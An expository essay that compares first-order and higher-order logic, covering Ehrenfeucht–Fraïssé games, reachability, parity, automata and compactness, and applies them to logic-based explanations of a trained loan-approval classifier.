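# First-order and higher-order logic: what each can quantify over, and what this means for logic-based explanations of trained models

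## Individuals, sets and relations as things to quantify over

First-order logic is a formal language for general statements about objects. Its quantifiers are "for every object" and "there is an object", and it combines them with "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". Second-order logic adds quantifiers over sets of objects and relations between objects. Higher-order logics also quantify over sets of sets, and so on. Gottlob Frege introduced second-order logic in 1879 and coined the term "second order" in 1884, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019). Logicians used it widely until the 1930s, when set theory started to take over as a foundation for mathematics.

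Some researchers explain the decisions of trained models with logical formulas, because a formula has exact truth conditions and a computer can often check it against the model. These formulas are usually first-order or weaker, so they can mention only individual cases and named features. A higher-order formula could also mention arbitrary groups of cases and arbitrary relations between them.

### A table of loan applicants

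Suppose a trained model has decided four loan applications.

| Applicant | Steady income | Home owner | Missed payments | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no | yes |
| Carla | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dev | no | no | no | no |

A structure consists of a non-empty collection of objects, called the domain, and the properties and relations of those objects. The domain here is Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev. Predicates are symbols for properties and relations. Each column supplies a predicate (Steady, Owner, Missed or Approved) that picks out the set of applicants with a "yes" in that column. A predicate can also take two objects. Let Guarantor(x, y) mean that x has promised to repay y's loan if y cannot, and suppose that Carla is Ana's guarantor and there are no others. Logicians also call a structure a "model", but "structure" avoids confusion with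 the trained model that made the decisions.

A variable such as x stands for an unspecified object in the domain. The formula Steady(x) ∧ ¬Missed(x), "x has a steady income and no missed payments", is true of Ana and Ben and false of Carla and Dev, so it defines the set {Ana, Ben}. Its variable is free, meaning that no quantifier governs it. Once quantifiers govern all the variables, the formula becomes a sentence, which is true or false in the structure as a whole. "Every approved applicant has a steady income" becomes

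∀x (Approved(x) → Steady(x)).

We evaluate the sentence by taking each object in turn as the value of x. An "if ... then" formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Both parts are true for Ana and Ben, and the first part is false for Carla and Dev, so the formula is true for all four and the sentence is true. Reversing the arrow makes the sentence false, because Carla has a steady income and the model refused her.

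A "there is" statement is true if at least one object satisfies its condition. The sentence ∃x ∃y (Guarantor(x, y) ∧ ¬Approved(x) ∧ Approved(y)), "some refused applicant is guarantor for an approved one", is true because of Carla and Ana. The quantifier rank of a formula is the greatest depth to which its quantifiers nest. This sentence has rank 2 because one quantifier is inside the other.

### Variables for sets and relations

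Second-order logic keeps all of this and adds capital-letter variables. The formula X(x) is true when the object x belongs to the set X. A sentence that begins with ∃X is true when at least one subset of the domain makes the rest true, and one that begins with ∀X is true when every subset does. A domain of four applicants has 16 subsets, from the empty set to all four. A subset need not match any column of the table, so X can be {Ben, Carla} as well as the set of home owners. *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2007), Herbert Enderton's older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes the great strength of second-order languages to this quantification over all subsets.

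Relation variables work the same way, with sets of ordered pairs as their values. Take this sentence:

∃R [∀x (Approved(x) → ∃y (¬Approved(y) ∧ R(x, y))) ∧ ∀x ∀y ∀z ((R(x, z) ∧ R(y, z)) → x = y)].

The sentence is true exactly when some relation links each approved applicant to a refused one and never links two applicants to the same partner. Such a relation exists exactly when there are at least as many refused applicants as approved ones. The pairs Ana–Carla and Ben–Dev form such a relation, so the sentence is true. The relation only has to exist as a set of pairs, whether or not anyone at the bank has heard of it.

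Monadic second-order logic, or MSO, adds only set variables to first-order logic. Full second-order logic also has variables for relations with any number of places and for functions from objects to objects. Neither has variables for sets of sets. Each feature of an applicant picks out the set of applicants who have it, so a regulator's list of the features that a lender may use is a set of sets, and a quantifier over all such lists belongs to third-order logic. (Enderton warns that some authors count differently and call these quantifiers fourth-order.) "Higher-order logic" is the general name for any logic, second-order or above, with quantifiers over sets, relations or functions.

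The number of values a variable can take grows very quickly from one kind to the next.

| Variable for | Number of values on n objects | 4 objects | 10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| an object | n | 4 | 10 |
| a set of objects | 2^n | 16 | 1,024 |
| a binary relation | 2^(n²) | 65,536 | 2^100, about 1.27 × 10^30 |
| a set of sets of objects | 2^(2^n) | 65,536 | 2^1024, about 1.8 × 10^308 |

The counts in the last three rows all come from the same reasoning. A set either includes or excludes each of the ten objects, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, sets. Ten objects form 100 ordered pairs, and a binary relation includes or excludes each pair, so there are 2^100 relations. A set of sets includes or excludes each of the 1,024 sets, so there are 2^1,024 sets of sets. A computer can run through 1,024 sets in an instant, but at a billion relations a second, it would need about 40 trillion years to run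 through the 2^100 relations. If the domain is infinite, the usual axioms of set theory do not determine how many subsets it has.

### When any set counts as a property

The sentence about steady incomes is a modest generalisation about one named feature. A more ambitious one would be: all approved applicants share some property that no refused applicant has. This looks like the beginning of an explanation, because it promises something that separates the two groups. In second-order logic it reads

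∃X ∀x [(Approved(x) → X(x)) ∧ (¬Approved(x) → ¬X(x))].

It is trivially true, because X can be the set {Ana, Ben}, which contains both approved applicants and neither refused applicant. No other set would work, since the two conditions together are met only by the set of approved applicants.

One approved applicant without a steady income would have refuted the sentence about incomes, but nothing could refute the sentence about a shared property. If the model had tossed a coin for each applicant, the set of approved applicants would have served as X, and if it had refused everyone, the empty set would have. The sentence is true in every structure that has a predicate Approved, so it carries no information about how the model decides. The sentence remains true under Henkin semantics, an alternative reading in which set variables range only over a specified collection of subsets, because that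 collection must contain every set that a formula defines, and Approved(x) is a formula.

This problem arose in philosophy long before anyone needed to explain a classifier. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, counted any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous, and concluded: "Because properties are so abundant, they are undiscriminating." The loan table illustrates his point. For any two of the four applicants, 4 of the 16 subsets contain both, 4 contain neither and 8 contain just one. So if likeness means sharing properties, and every set is a property, Ana is as much like Ben as she is like Dev, and all pairs are equally alike. *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds a parallel result for change: if an object changes whenever it gains or loses a property, then everything is always changing.

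A form of this difficulty also arises in machine learning. The textbook ArtInt considers a learner that may use any Boolean function as its hypothesis. The most general hypothesis that fits the examples then always labels the negative examples already seen as negative and everything else as positive. It lists the negative examples without explaining why they are negative.

So an explanation has to restrict which sets count. Lewis's remedy was to single out a small class of "natural" properties, the ones responsible for real resemblance and causal power. In a footnote he considers a relation of resemblance that holds when some perfectly natural property belongs to all of one group and to none of another. Adding "perfectly natural" to the loan sentence gives it the same form, so that it is no longer trivially true and could be false.

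If X may only be a set that one of the loan table's three feature columns picks out, or the complement of such a set, the sentence is false. The set of applicants with steady income includes Carla, the set with a clean payment record includes Dev, and the set of home owners excludes Ben. If X may also be defined by combining two columns, the sentence is true again, because "steady income and no missed payments" picks out {Ana, Ben}. Its truth is now informative, since it means that two columns are enough to define a suitable set.

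But excluding the Approved column is too weak a restriction by itself, and the allowed combinations must also be limited. All four applicants have different rows, so a long enough formula can pick out any of the 16 subsets by writing out the rows of its members and joining them with "or". If the model had approved Ana and Dev instead, a formula of this kind would have fitted those approvals perfectly.

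A practical answer is to limit the length of the formula. *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (2023) looks for the formula with the smallest error at each length, and stops increasing the length when the formulas begin to do significantly better on the training data than on test data. The resulting formulas are 6, 8 and 7 symbols long. This also resembles Lewis's view, on one reading of his scattered remarks, that a property is more natural the more simply it can be defined from the perfectly natural ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether that proposal works. Length is a flawed measure because it depends on the columns one starts with. If the bank kept a single column headed "sound record" for people with a steady income and no missed payments, the explanation would shrink to one predicate, but the model would be no simpler.

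### Sets, properties or pluralities

Logicians have also argued about what a second-order variable ranges over. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), W. V. Quine held that variables belong where names can stand, and that predicates are not names. He also complained that second-order logic hides set theory's "staggering existential assumptions", and called it "set theory in sheep's clothing". His example was ∃G ∀x (G(x) ↔ F(x)), which means that there is a set whose members are exactly the Fs. With "Approved" in place of F, this is equivalent to the loan sentence. The formula seems to follow from the triviality that every F is an F, but Quine worried that this inference introduces a set without acknowledging it.

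George Boolos (1975), in *On Second-Order Logic*, replied to Quine that a variable in predicate position can range over sets without naming them, just as the predicate "walks" has a set of walkers without being that set's name. He answered the charge of staggering assumptions by pointing out that "some set has two different members" is not a truth of second-order logic, because it fails in a domain with only one object. But his defence required every domain to be a set, so nobody could use second-order logic to talk about all sets at once.

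Nine years later, in *To Be is to be a Value of a Variable*, Boolos (1984) dropped that restriction and proposed reading "there is a set X" as the ordinary plural "there are some things", with a separate clause for the case where X is empty. His example was a bowl of well over two hundred Cheerios. The Cheerios have more than 10^60 subsets, but a person eating them is eating Cheerios, not a set, and talking about "some Cheerios" doesn't assume that anything exists beyond the Cheerios themselves.

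I think it is fair to Boolos's critics to add that the plural reading has limits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) explains that plural quantification gives no natural sense to quantifiers over relations unless ordered pairs can be treated as objects. It therefore suits monadic second-order logic (MSO) better than full second-order logic. Pluralities also behave differently from properties when the facts change. If Ana had missed a payment, she would have lacked the property of having a clean record, but she would still have been one of the two people Ana and Ben. This matters for explanation because a reason for a decision should help us work out what would have happened otherwise, and a list of people does not.

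The loan sentence has the same problem on each of these readings. The approved applicants form a set, being approved is a property, and "they" are people who include every approved applicant and no refused applicant.

### Explanation formulas and explanation queries

Logic enters the explanation of trained models in two roles, and the objects in the domain are different in each.

An explanation formula states when a trained model gives a certain output. Suppose the bank's model approves exactly those applicants, past or future, who have a steady income and no missed payments. Then Steady(x) ∧ ¬Missed(x) is an explanation formula for approval. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) starts from "class formulas" of this kind, each satisfied by exactly the inputs in its class, and *Why this and not that?* (2025) also gives each class such a formula. Features can also be numbers. *Generalizing Logic-based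 Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) writes a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, as a first-order formula. It explains a decision by a subset of the input's feature values that logically guarantees that decision.

*Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) defines how a formula can explain a whole model or a single decision. For a whole model, the explanation is the shortest formula equivalent to it. For a single decision, it is the shortest formula that has the same truth value as the model's output on that input and guarantees the same output on every other input where it has that value. Steady(x) alone explains Dev's refusal, because it is false of Dev and the model refuses whenever it is false. Explaining Ana's approval requires both conditions.

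An explanation query is a formula that one asks of a trained model, and its answers are the explanations. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021) proposed a language for such queries, called FOIL, in which users specify what they want to know and leave the method of computation to the system. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, set out the structure behind it. The objects in the domain are partial inputs, in which each yes/no feature has the value 1, the value 0 or no value. One predicate, Pos, holds of the complete inputs that the model accepts. Another, ⊆, holds between two partial inputs when the second agrees with the first wherever the first has a value. The formula

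AllPos(y) := ∀z ((y ⊆ z ∧ Full(z)) → Pos(z))

is then true of a partial input y when the model accepts every way of completing it; Full(z) means that z has no gaps.

With the features in the order of the table, Ana is (1, 1, 0). To find out why the model approved her, we look for the parts of (1, 1, 0) that satisfy AllPos. These are (1, 1, 0) itself and (1, –, 0), where the dash marks a missing value. The second is an abductive explanation because its values guarantee the output, and removing either one breaks the guarantee. It has the same content as the explanation formula for approval, but here it is an object in the domain. The query doesn't refer to incomes or payments, so it works on any model with yes/no features.

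The quantifier ∀z in this query is first-order because it ranges over objects of the domain, which here are partial inputs. Each partial input stands for a set of complete inputs, its completions. Three yes/no features allow 8 complete inputs, which have 256 subsets, but only 27 of those subsets correspond to partial inputs. The domain therefore already limits which sets are represented. The partial input (1, –, 0) stands for exactly the rows of Ana and Ben. No partial input stands for exactly the rows of Ana and Dev, because they share only the absence of missed payments, and (–, –, 0) also covers Ben's row.

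## Properties that first-order formulas cannot express

First-order logic cannot express some properties even when every relevant object is in the domain. Suppose a bank's records show who has promised to repay whose loan. An auditor might ask whether a chain of such promises leads from one applicant to another, whether the bank approved an even number of applications, or whether it approved more than it refused. No first-order formula can express any of these properties for banks of every size, although a short program can check each one.

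These limits apply when one formula must work for structures of any size. First-order logic can fully describe any single finite structure, and the University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory Lecture 7* (2025) gives a method. For a structure with three objects, the sentence begins "there are objects x, y and z, all different, and every object is one of them", then lists which relations hold among them and which do not. It is true only in exact copies of that structure. Joining such sentences with "or" covers any finite list of structures. For any two finite structures that are not copies of each other, some first-order sentence is true in one and false in the other, so a proof of inexpressibility can't rest on a single pair of finite structures.

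We can prove that first-order logic cannot express a property by finding, for every number q, two structures that satisfy exactly the same sentences of quantifier rank q or less, although only one of them has the property. This is enough because every sentence has some rank and cannot distinguish the pair for that rank. The method is also complete, since according to *The Power of the Depth of Iteration in Defining Relations by Induction* (2015), such pairs exist at every rank whenever first-order logic cannot define a property.

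### The Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game

Logicians use a game to check that two structures satisfy the same sentences up to some rank. Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, play a fixed number of rounds, q, and each round has two steps.

1. Spoiler chooses either structure and picks an object in it.
2. Duplicator picks an object in the other structure.

Spoiler may switch structures from one round to the next. After q rounds the choices form q pairs. Duplicator wins if two picks in one structure are the same object exactly when their partners are, and each predicate or relation holds of picked objects exactly when it holds of their partners.

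By the Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé theorem, Duplicator has a winning strategy for the q-round game on two structures exactly when the structures satisfy the same first-order sentences of quantifier rank at most q. Dawar, in *Topics in Logic and Complexity*, dates the theorem to Fraïssé in 1954 and Ehrenfeucht in 1961, and notes that it assumes a finite vocabulary without function symbols.

One half of the proof turns quantifiers into moves. Suppose ∃x ψ(x) is true in structure A and false in structure B. Spoiler picks an object in A that satisfies ψ. Nothing in B satisfies ψ, so Duplicator has to answer with an object that does not. If the sentence is ∀x ψ(x), Spoiler instead picks a counterexample in B. Each round removes one layer of quantifiers. After the last round, the objects picked in A and those picked in B differ on a formula with no quantifiers, so the pairs do not match.

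The other half relies on the fact that a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many formulas of each rank that differ in meaning. A single formula can therefore sum up everything true of an object at a given rank, and Duplicator replies with an object that satisfies the same formula. The theorem also holds for formulas with free variables, the usual form of an explanation formula. *A Rank-Preserving Gaifman Normal Form* (2026) states this version, in which the game starts with some objects already chosen.

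The sets {a, b, c} and {1, 2, 3, 4} have no predicates defined on them, so a game played on them depends only on which picks are the same object. A three-round game might go as follows.

| Round | Spoiler | Duplicator | Why the reply works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a | any object will do |
| 2 | b | 3 | b is new, so 3 must be new |
| 3 | 4 | c | 4 is new, and c is still unused |

If Spoiler picks an object again, Duplicator repeats its partner. If Spoiler picks a new one, Duplicator must also pick a new one, and a set of three objects has enough for three rounds. Duplicator therefore always wins the three-round game, so no sentence of rank 3 distinguishes the two sets. In a fourth round, Spoiler picks the last unused number and Duplicator has no new object to pick. The corresponding sentence, "there are four different objects", has rank 4.

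The same strategy works at every rank. Duplicator wins q rounds on bare sets of q and q + 1 objects, and one of these numbers is even and the other odd, so no first-order sentence of any rank is true in exactly the structures with an even number of objects. Dawar concludes more generally that if a first-order sentence defines a set of possible sizes for bare sets, that set is finite or leaves out only finitely many sizes. A first-order sentence can therefore express "between 3 and 7 objects" or "more than 100 objects", but not "a multiple of three".

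For unordered structures, there is another proof that no first-order sentence can express "even". As the size of the structures grows, the proportion of structures of that size that satisfy a given first-order sentence tends to 0 or to 1, but the proportion that satisfy "even" keeps alternating between 0 and 1. Unlike the proof that uses the game, this one fails when the objects are linearly ordered.

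An order does help Spoiler, who can distinguish an ordered row of seven objects from a row of six in three rounds. Spoiler first picks the middle of the seven, leaving three on each side, and Duplicator's reply in the row of six leaves at most two on one side. On that side of the row of seven, Spoiler picks the middle of the three objects, leaving one on either side of it. Duplicator's reply must leave at least one of the corresponding sides empty. Spoiler then picks the object on that side in the row of seven, and Duplicator has nothing to match it. With rows of seven and eight, however, Duplicator can survive three rounds.

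The University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory Lecture 8* (2025) states that Duplicator wins q rounds on any two rows with at least 2^q − 1 objects each. Duplicator does this by keeping corresponding gaps either equal or too long to be told apart in the remaining rounds. A sentence with quantifiers nested ten deep therefore can't distinguish a row of 1,023 objects from a row of 1,024. *Two first-order logics of permutations* (2018) uses such pairs, with 2^q − 1 and 2^q objects, to prove that first-order logic cannot express evenness, even on ordered structures.

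### Reachability

First-order logic can express the existence of a chain of fixed length. Suppose E(x, y) means that a graph has an edge from x to y, for example because x is a guarantor for y. Then ∃z (E(s, z) ∧ E(z, t)) expresses that there is a chain of two steps from s to t, and a longer formula covers every chain of up to ten steps. Reachability means that there is a chain of some length, with no limit fixed in advance.

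The impossibility follows from the result about even numbers. We can turn a row of n objects into a graph by joining each object to the one two places further on, and the first object to the last. With five objects, the edges are 1–3, 3–5, 2–4 and 1–5, so 2 and 4 are cut off. With six, the odd positions form one chain, the even positions form another, and the edge 1–6 joins them. The graph is connected exactly when n is even. Its edges can be defined from the order using the first-order conditions "exactly one object lies between x and y", "x is first" and "y is last". If a first-order sentence expressed connectivity, we could replace each use of the edge relation E with this definition and obtain a first-order sentence for evenness, which does not exist. Reachability has no first-order formula either, since putting ∀s ∀t in front of one would express connectivity.

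Hanf's locality theorem shows more directly why this happens. If we can match the objects of two structures one to one, so that matched objects have identical surroundings out to distance 3^p, then the two structures satisfy the same first-order sentences of rank p. For rank 2 the distance is 9. In both a single cycle of 42 objects and a pair of separate cycles of 21, everything within nine steps of any object forms a line of 19 objects. So no rank-2 sentence distinguishes the two structures, although only the single cycle is connected. The same argument works for higher ranks with longer cycles. Dawar lists acyclicity, planarity and colourability with two colours as further properties that first-order formulas cannot express because of locality.

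One set quantifier is enough to express reachability:

∀X [(X(s) ∧ ∀x ∀y ((X(x) ∧ E(x, y)) → X(y))) → X(t)].

In words, every set that contains s and is closed under following edges also contains t. If there is a chain from s to t, membership passes along it, so t belongs to every such set. If there is no chain, the set of everything reachable from s is a counterexample, because it contains s, is closed and leaves out t. In the loan table, Carla is Ana's guarantor, and there are no other guarantor relationships. Any closed set that contains Carla must contain Ana, but {Carla, Ana} is closed and leaves out Ben. So when s is Carla, the formula is true if t is Ana and false if t is Ben.

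The sentence about a property shared by all approved applicants was trivial because any set could count as the property. Allowing any set does not make this formula trivial, because it requires t to be in every closed set, and including odd sets can only make that requirement harder to satisfy.

The quantifier has to be "for every set" in the general case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ronald Fagin proved in 1975 that no formula consisting of "there is a set" quantifiers followed by a first-order part expresses connectivity. Dawar's version of the proof starts with a cycle so long that, for any choice of sets, some pattern of membership must recur at two distant places. Cutting the cycle at those places and rejoining the ends gives two shorter cycles with the same local patterns, and the first-order part cannot distinguish them from the original.

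Reachability between two given objects is slightly easier to express than connectivity. According to lecture slides from the National Technical University of Athens, a formula beginning "there is a set" can express it on undirected graphs without loops. The set contains the objects on a shortest path between the two. Each end of the path has one neighbour in the set and every other member has two, which a first-order formula can check. This approach fails on directed graphs.

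A formula can also define reachability without variables for arbitrary sets by using a fixed-point operator, which defines a relation by repeating a rule until nothing changes. For reachability, the rule starts with s and then adds every object one edge away from an object already added. Senellart and Gnatenko (2026), in *Descriptive Complexity in Lean*, write this as a single formula. They also built Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé games in the proof assistant Lean and used them in a computer-checked proof that adding a reachability operator makes first-order logic strictly stronger on ordered structures.

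### Even numbers

Even with quantifiers over sets, a formula cannot express that a bare domain has an even number of objects. Jelínek and Opler (2025) note in *Monadic Second-Order Logic of Permutations* that monadic second-order logic (MSO) cannot define the graphs with an even number of vertices. Dawar describes a version of the game for MSO in which Spoiler may pick a whole set in one structure and Duplicator must answer with a set in the other. On a bare domain, a set only divides the objects into members and non-members. Duplicator copies the small parts of each division exactly and puts the one extra object in a large part, where Spoiler cannot detect it in a few rounds.

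If the objects are in order, MSO succeeds. The trick is to ask for a set of alternate positions, as in the University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory Lecture 9* (2025):

∃X [X(min) ∧ ¬X(max) ∧ ∀u ∀v (Next(u, v) → (X(u) ↔ ¬X(v)))].

Here min and max are the first and last objects, and Next(u, v) means that v comes immediately after u. First-order logic can define all three from the order. The conditions require X to contain every other object, starting with the first, so the last object is outside X exactly when the number of objects is even. With the four loan applicants in alphabetical order, X is {Ana, Carla}. Dev, the last applicant, is outside X, so the sentence is true. If a fifth applicant came after Dev, that applicant would have to be in X, and the sentence would be false.

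With a small change, the same method counts approvals instead of applicants. Let X contain each position at which the number of approvals so far is odd. For Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev the running totals are 1, 2, 2 and 2, so X is {Ana}, and since Dev is outside X, the total is even. To find the remainder after division by r, we use r sets, one for each possible remainder. Jelínek and Opler extend this to counts of pairs and longer tuples. On any ordered structure, MSO can express that the number of pairs satisfying a given formula leaves a given remainder after division by r.

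The answer is the same whichever order we use, whether alphabetical order or order of arrival. In practice some order is nearly always available, because a computer stores the rows of a table one after another.

Without an order we need a relation variable, which can divide the objects into couples:

∃R ∀x [¬R(x, x) ∧ ∃y (R(x, y) ∧ R(y, x)) ∧ ∀y ∀z ((R(x, y) ∧ R(x, z)) → y = z)].

A finite domain has an even number of objects exactly when some two-place relation pairs them off, so that every object has exactly one partner, the partnership is mutual, and no object is its own partner. A related property is whether a given two-place relation contains an even number of pairs. Formulas that quantify over two-place relations can express this property. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1983 that formulas that quantify over sets instead cannot, if they have to start with either "there is a set" quantifiers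 only or "for every set" quantifiers only.

### More As than Bs

No first-order sentence can express that there are more As than Bs. To show this, the game is played on one structure with q As and q Bs and another with q + 1 As and q Bs. Duplicator's strategy is almost the same as on bare sets. Duplicator answers an A with an A and a B with a B, and repeats a partner when Spoiler repeats an object. For every q, this strategy lasts q rounds, although only the second structure has more As than Bs.

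First-order logic can count up to any fixed number. "There are at least three As" needs three quantifiers, and "at least n As" needs n. Van Benthem and Icard (2025), in *Interleaving Logic and Counting*, call this counting "in the syntax", because the length of the formula depends on the number. Their example is the inference that if twenty farmers own at most 15 cows each, at least two of them own the same number. This follows from the general principle that if n objects go into k boxes and n is larger than k, some box holds at least two. First-order logic can express and prove this principle for any particular n and k, but it needs a new formula for each case. When both numbers vary from structure to structure, as with approvals and refusals, no single formula covers every case.

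A relation variable solves the problem by pairing objects off, with no need to count them. The sentence about approved and refused applicants did this for "at least as many", and "more" takes one further condition:

∃R [∀y (B(y) → ∃x (A(x) ∧ R(y, x))) ∧ ∀x ∀y ∀z ((R(y, x) ∧ R(z, x)) → y = z) ∧ ∃x (A(x) ∧ ∀y ¬R(y, x))].

The first two conditions give each B an A of its own, as before, and the third leaves at least one A unlinked. On a finite domain, this is possible exactly when there are more As than Bs. In the loan table, linking the two refused applicants to different approved ones leaves no approved applicant unlinked, so "more approved than refused" is correctly false. "Most As are Bs" likewise means that there are more As that are Bs than As that are not.

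Another option is to add comparison of counts to first-order logic as a new basic operation. Van Benthem and Icard show that this operation, together with predicates and "x is different from y", is enough to define "not", "if ... then" and both first-order quantifiers. For example, "there is an A" can be written as "there are more As than objects different from themselves".

MSO can express evenness when the objects are ordered. Even with an order, it cannot compare the number of As with the number of Bs, and the quickest explanation uses automata.

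### Strings and automata

A string of letters is an ordered structure. Its domain is the set of positions in the string, and each letter has a predicate that is true of the positions where that letter occurs. For example, a month of loan decisions in order of date, with A for an approval and B for a refusal, is a string.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. It processes a string one letter at a time, and its current state and the next letter determine its new state. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. The Büchi–Elgot–Trakhtenbrot theorem, from around 1960, states that an MSO sentence defines a set of finite strings exactly when some finite automaton accepts those strings and no others. These sets are called regular languages. A computer can therefore check a fixed MSO sentence in a single pass through the string.

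To turn an automaton into a sentence, we use one set variable for each state. The sentence is true exactly when there are sets that divide the positions by state so that the first position has the right state, each step to the next position follows the automaton's rules, and the last state is accepting. The sentence for evenness is essentially the two-state case.

The other direction builds an automaton piece by piece from the parts of the formula. Letters carry extra marks that show which positions belong to which variables. Standard constructions combine automata for "and" and swap acceptance and rejection for "not". For ∃X, we erase the marks for X, and the new automaton accepts a string if the old one accepts it with some choice of those marks.

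The University of Washington's *Finite Model Theory Lecture 10* (2025) presents a counterpart to this theorem for first-order logic. First-order sentences define exactly the star-free languages. These are the sets of strings that we can build from single letters and the empty string with "or", "followed by" and "not", without the star operation, "repeat any number of times".

Some patterns that look like repetition are star-free. For example, a string of bs of any length is one that doesn't contain an a. A string of the form ababab, of any length, is one that never has two equal letters in a row, doesn't begin with b and doesn't end with a. But strings made up of an even number of as have no star-free description, because it would give a first-order sentence for evenness on ordered rows, and no such sentence exists, by the game argument.

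The last two patterns show what a set quantifier adds. If we replace both letters with c in the strings of the form ababab, we get the set of all strings made up of an even number of cs. First-order logic can define the original pattern but not the new one, only because we can no longer see which positions had an a and which had a b. Putting ∃X in front of a formula that describes positions with an alternating mark hides the mark in the same way.

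No finite automaton accepts exactly the strings with more As than Bs, so no MSO formula defines that set. Suppose an automaton with k states accepted exactly these strings. There are k + 1 strings consisting of 0 to k As, which is more than the number of states, so two of them, with i and j As (i < j), must lead to the same state. If i Bs are added to the end of each, the automaton must again finish in the same state for both. But it should reject i As followed by i Bs and accept j As followed by i Bs.

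Jelínek and Opler represent a permutation as two orders on the same objects, such as two lenders' rankings of the same applicants. A fixed point is then an applicant who has the same place in both rankings, which means that equally many applicants come before them in each. No MSO sentence expresses that a fixed point exists, because this again requires comparing two numbers with no upper limit.

### When the number of features is fixed

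All of these results are about a single formula that must work for structures of every size. Graphs and texts vary in size, but a classifier for loan applications usually has a fixed number of features. Arenas and colleagues treat such a classifier as a function that assigns yes or no to every combination of n yes/no features. Every such function has a formula, because we can describe each accepted input and join the descriptions with "or", as with the rows of the loan table. Each feature has its own symbol in the formula, so there is nothing to quantify over. Formulas can therefore express every property of the inputs, and the remaining limit is their length.

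Suppose a model has 21 yes/no features and accepts an input when more than half of the features are "yes". We want to write this as a list of rules, each of which names feature values that guarantee acceptance. A rule must name at least 11 features with the value "yes", because if it named only 10, the other 11 could all be "no". Any 11 "yes" values guarantee acceptance, and there are 352,716 ways to choose 11 features out of 21. The list needs a rule for each of these choices, because an input with exactly 11 "yes" values satisfies only the rule that names those 11.

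The list of rules is even longer for parity, where the model accepts an input when an odd number of the 21 features are "yes". Changing any one feature changes the output, so a rule that left a feature out would also cover inputs that the model rejects. Each rule must therefore fix all 21 values and can cover only one input. Half of the 2,097,152 inputs have an odd number of "yes" values, so the list has 1,048,576 rules. For the same reason, the abductive explanation of any decision by this model is the entire input.

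These numbers depend on the format, however. A formula that nests "and" and "or" inside each other can be much shorter. For parity, we can split the 21 features into groups of 11 and 10. The number of "yes" values is odd exactly when one group has an odd number of them and the other doesn't. A formula expressing this condition mentions each group twice. If we keep splitting the groups in the same way until single features remain, the resulting formula mentions features 496 times, compared with about 22 million times in the list of rules.

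The majority condition can also be split into conditions on smaller groups of features. At least 11 of the 21 features are "yes" exactly when, for some number i, at least i of the first 11 and at least 11 − i of the other 10 are "yes". Repeatedly halving the groups in this way gives a formula with 1,459 mentions of features, whereas the list of rules has almost 3.9 million.

| Features | Majority: rules in a plain list | Majority: mentions in a nested formula | Parity: rules in a plain list | Parity: mentions in a nested formula |
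|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 16 | 28 |
| 11 | 462 | 137 | 1,024 | 136 |
| 21 | 352,716 | 1,459 | 1,048,576 | 496 |

The nested formulas come from simple halving, and cleverer constructions may be even shorter. A computer can easily handle 496 mentions, but I doubt anyone would accept them as an explanation when the rule they encode can be stated as "an odd number of features are yes". A logic that can quantify over features and count them can express that rule in a formula of the same length for 21 features and for 2,100.

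A richer logic can do this only for some functions. There are 2^(2^21) functions that assign yes or no to each input with 21 binary features, a number with 631,306 digits. Formulas of up to 400,000 symbols, written in an alphabet of 32 symbols, can describe far fewer than half of them. This count doesn't depend on what the symbols mean, so it applies to higher-order formulas as much as to lists of rules. Most functions of 21 features therefore have no short description in any logic, and a trained model has a short explanation only if the function it has learned is one of the exceptions.

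## Proof and computation with each kind of quantifier

Second-order logic can express reachability, evenness and "more As than Bs" in one sentence each, and first-order logic cannot express any of them. People who still write explanations in first-order logic usually do so because computers can do more with it. They can search for a proof that one sentence follows from others and quickly check whether a sentence is true in a given structure. Both advantages are narrower than they first appear.

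### Proof in first-order logic

Suppose the bank explains its model with the sentence

∀x (Approved(x) ↔ (Steady(x) ∧ ¬Missed(x))).

The bank wants to assure a regulator that every refused applicant with a steady income has missed a payment. Carla is the only such applicant in the loan table, but the regulator cares about every group of applicants the bank could have, and nobody can check infinitely many tables. A proof covers all of them. If a refused applicant with a steady income had missed no payments, then by the bank's sentence they would be approved, which they are not. So every such applicant has missed a payment.

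A sentence follows from some premises if it is true in every structure where all the premises are true. A proof system is sound if it proves only sentences that follow, and complete if it proves all of them. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that first-order logic has a system with both properties. A computer can generate all possible proofs in order of length, so if a first-order sentence follows from the premises, the computer will eventually find a proof.

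Completeness implies the compactness theorem, which states that if every finite part of a set of first-order sentences is true in some structure, then some structure makes the whole set true. If no structure makes the whole set true, then by completeness there is a proof of a contradiction from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* points out that every derivation has finitely many steps and so needs only finitely many premises. The premises of this proof are therefore a finite part of the set that no structure makes true. It follows that any first-order conclusion that follows from infinitely many assumptions also follows from finitely many of them. For example, if a claim about a trained model follows from an infinite list of facts, one for each possible income, then finitely many of those facts are enough.

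Compactness also limits what first-order logic can express. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Compactness Theorem* uses it to prove that no first-order sentence is true in exactly the finite structures. If there were such a sentence, we could form a set containing it along with "there is at least one object", "there are at least two objects" and so on for every whole number. Every finite subset of this set would be true in a large enough finite structure. By compactness, the whole set would then be true in some structure, which would have to be finite but have more objects than any finite number, which is impossible.

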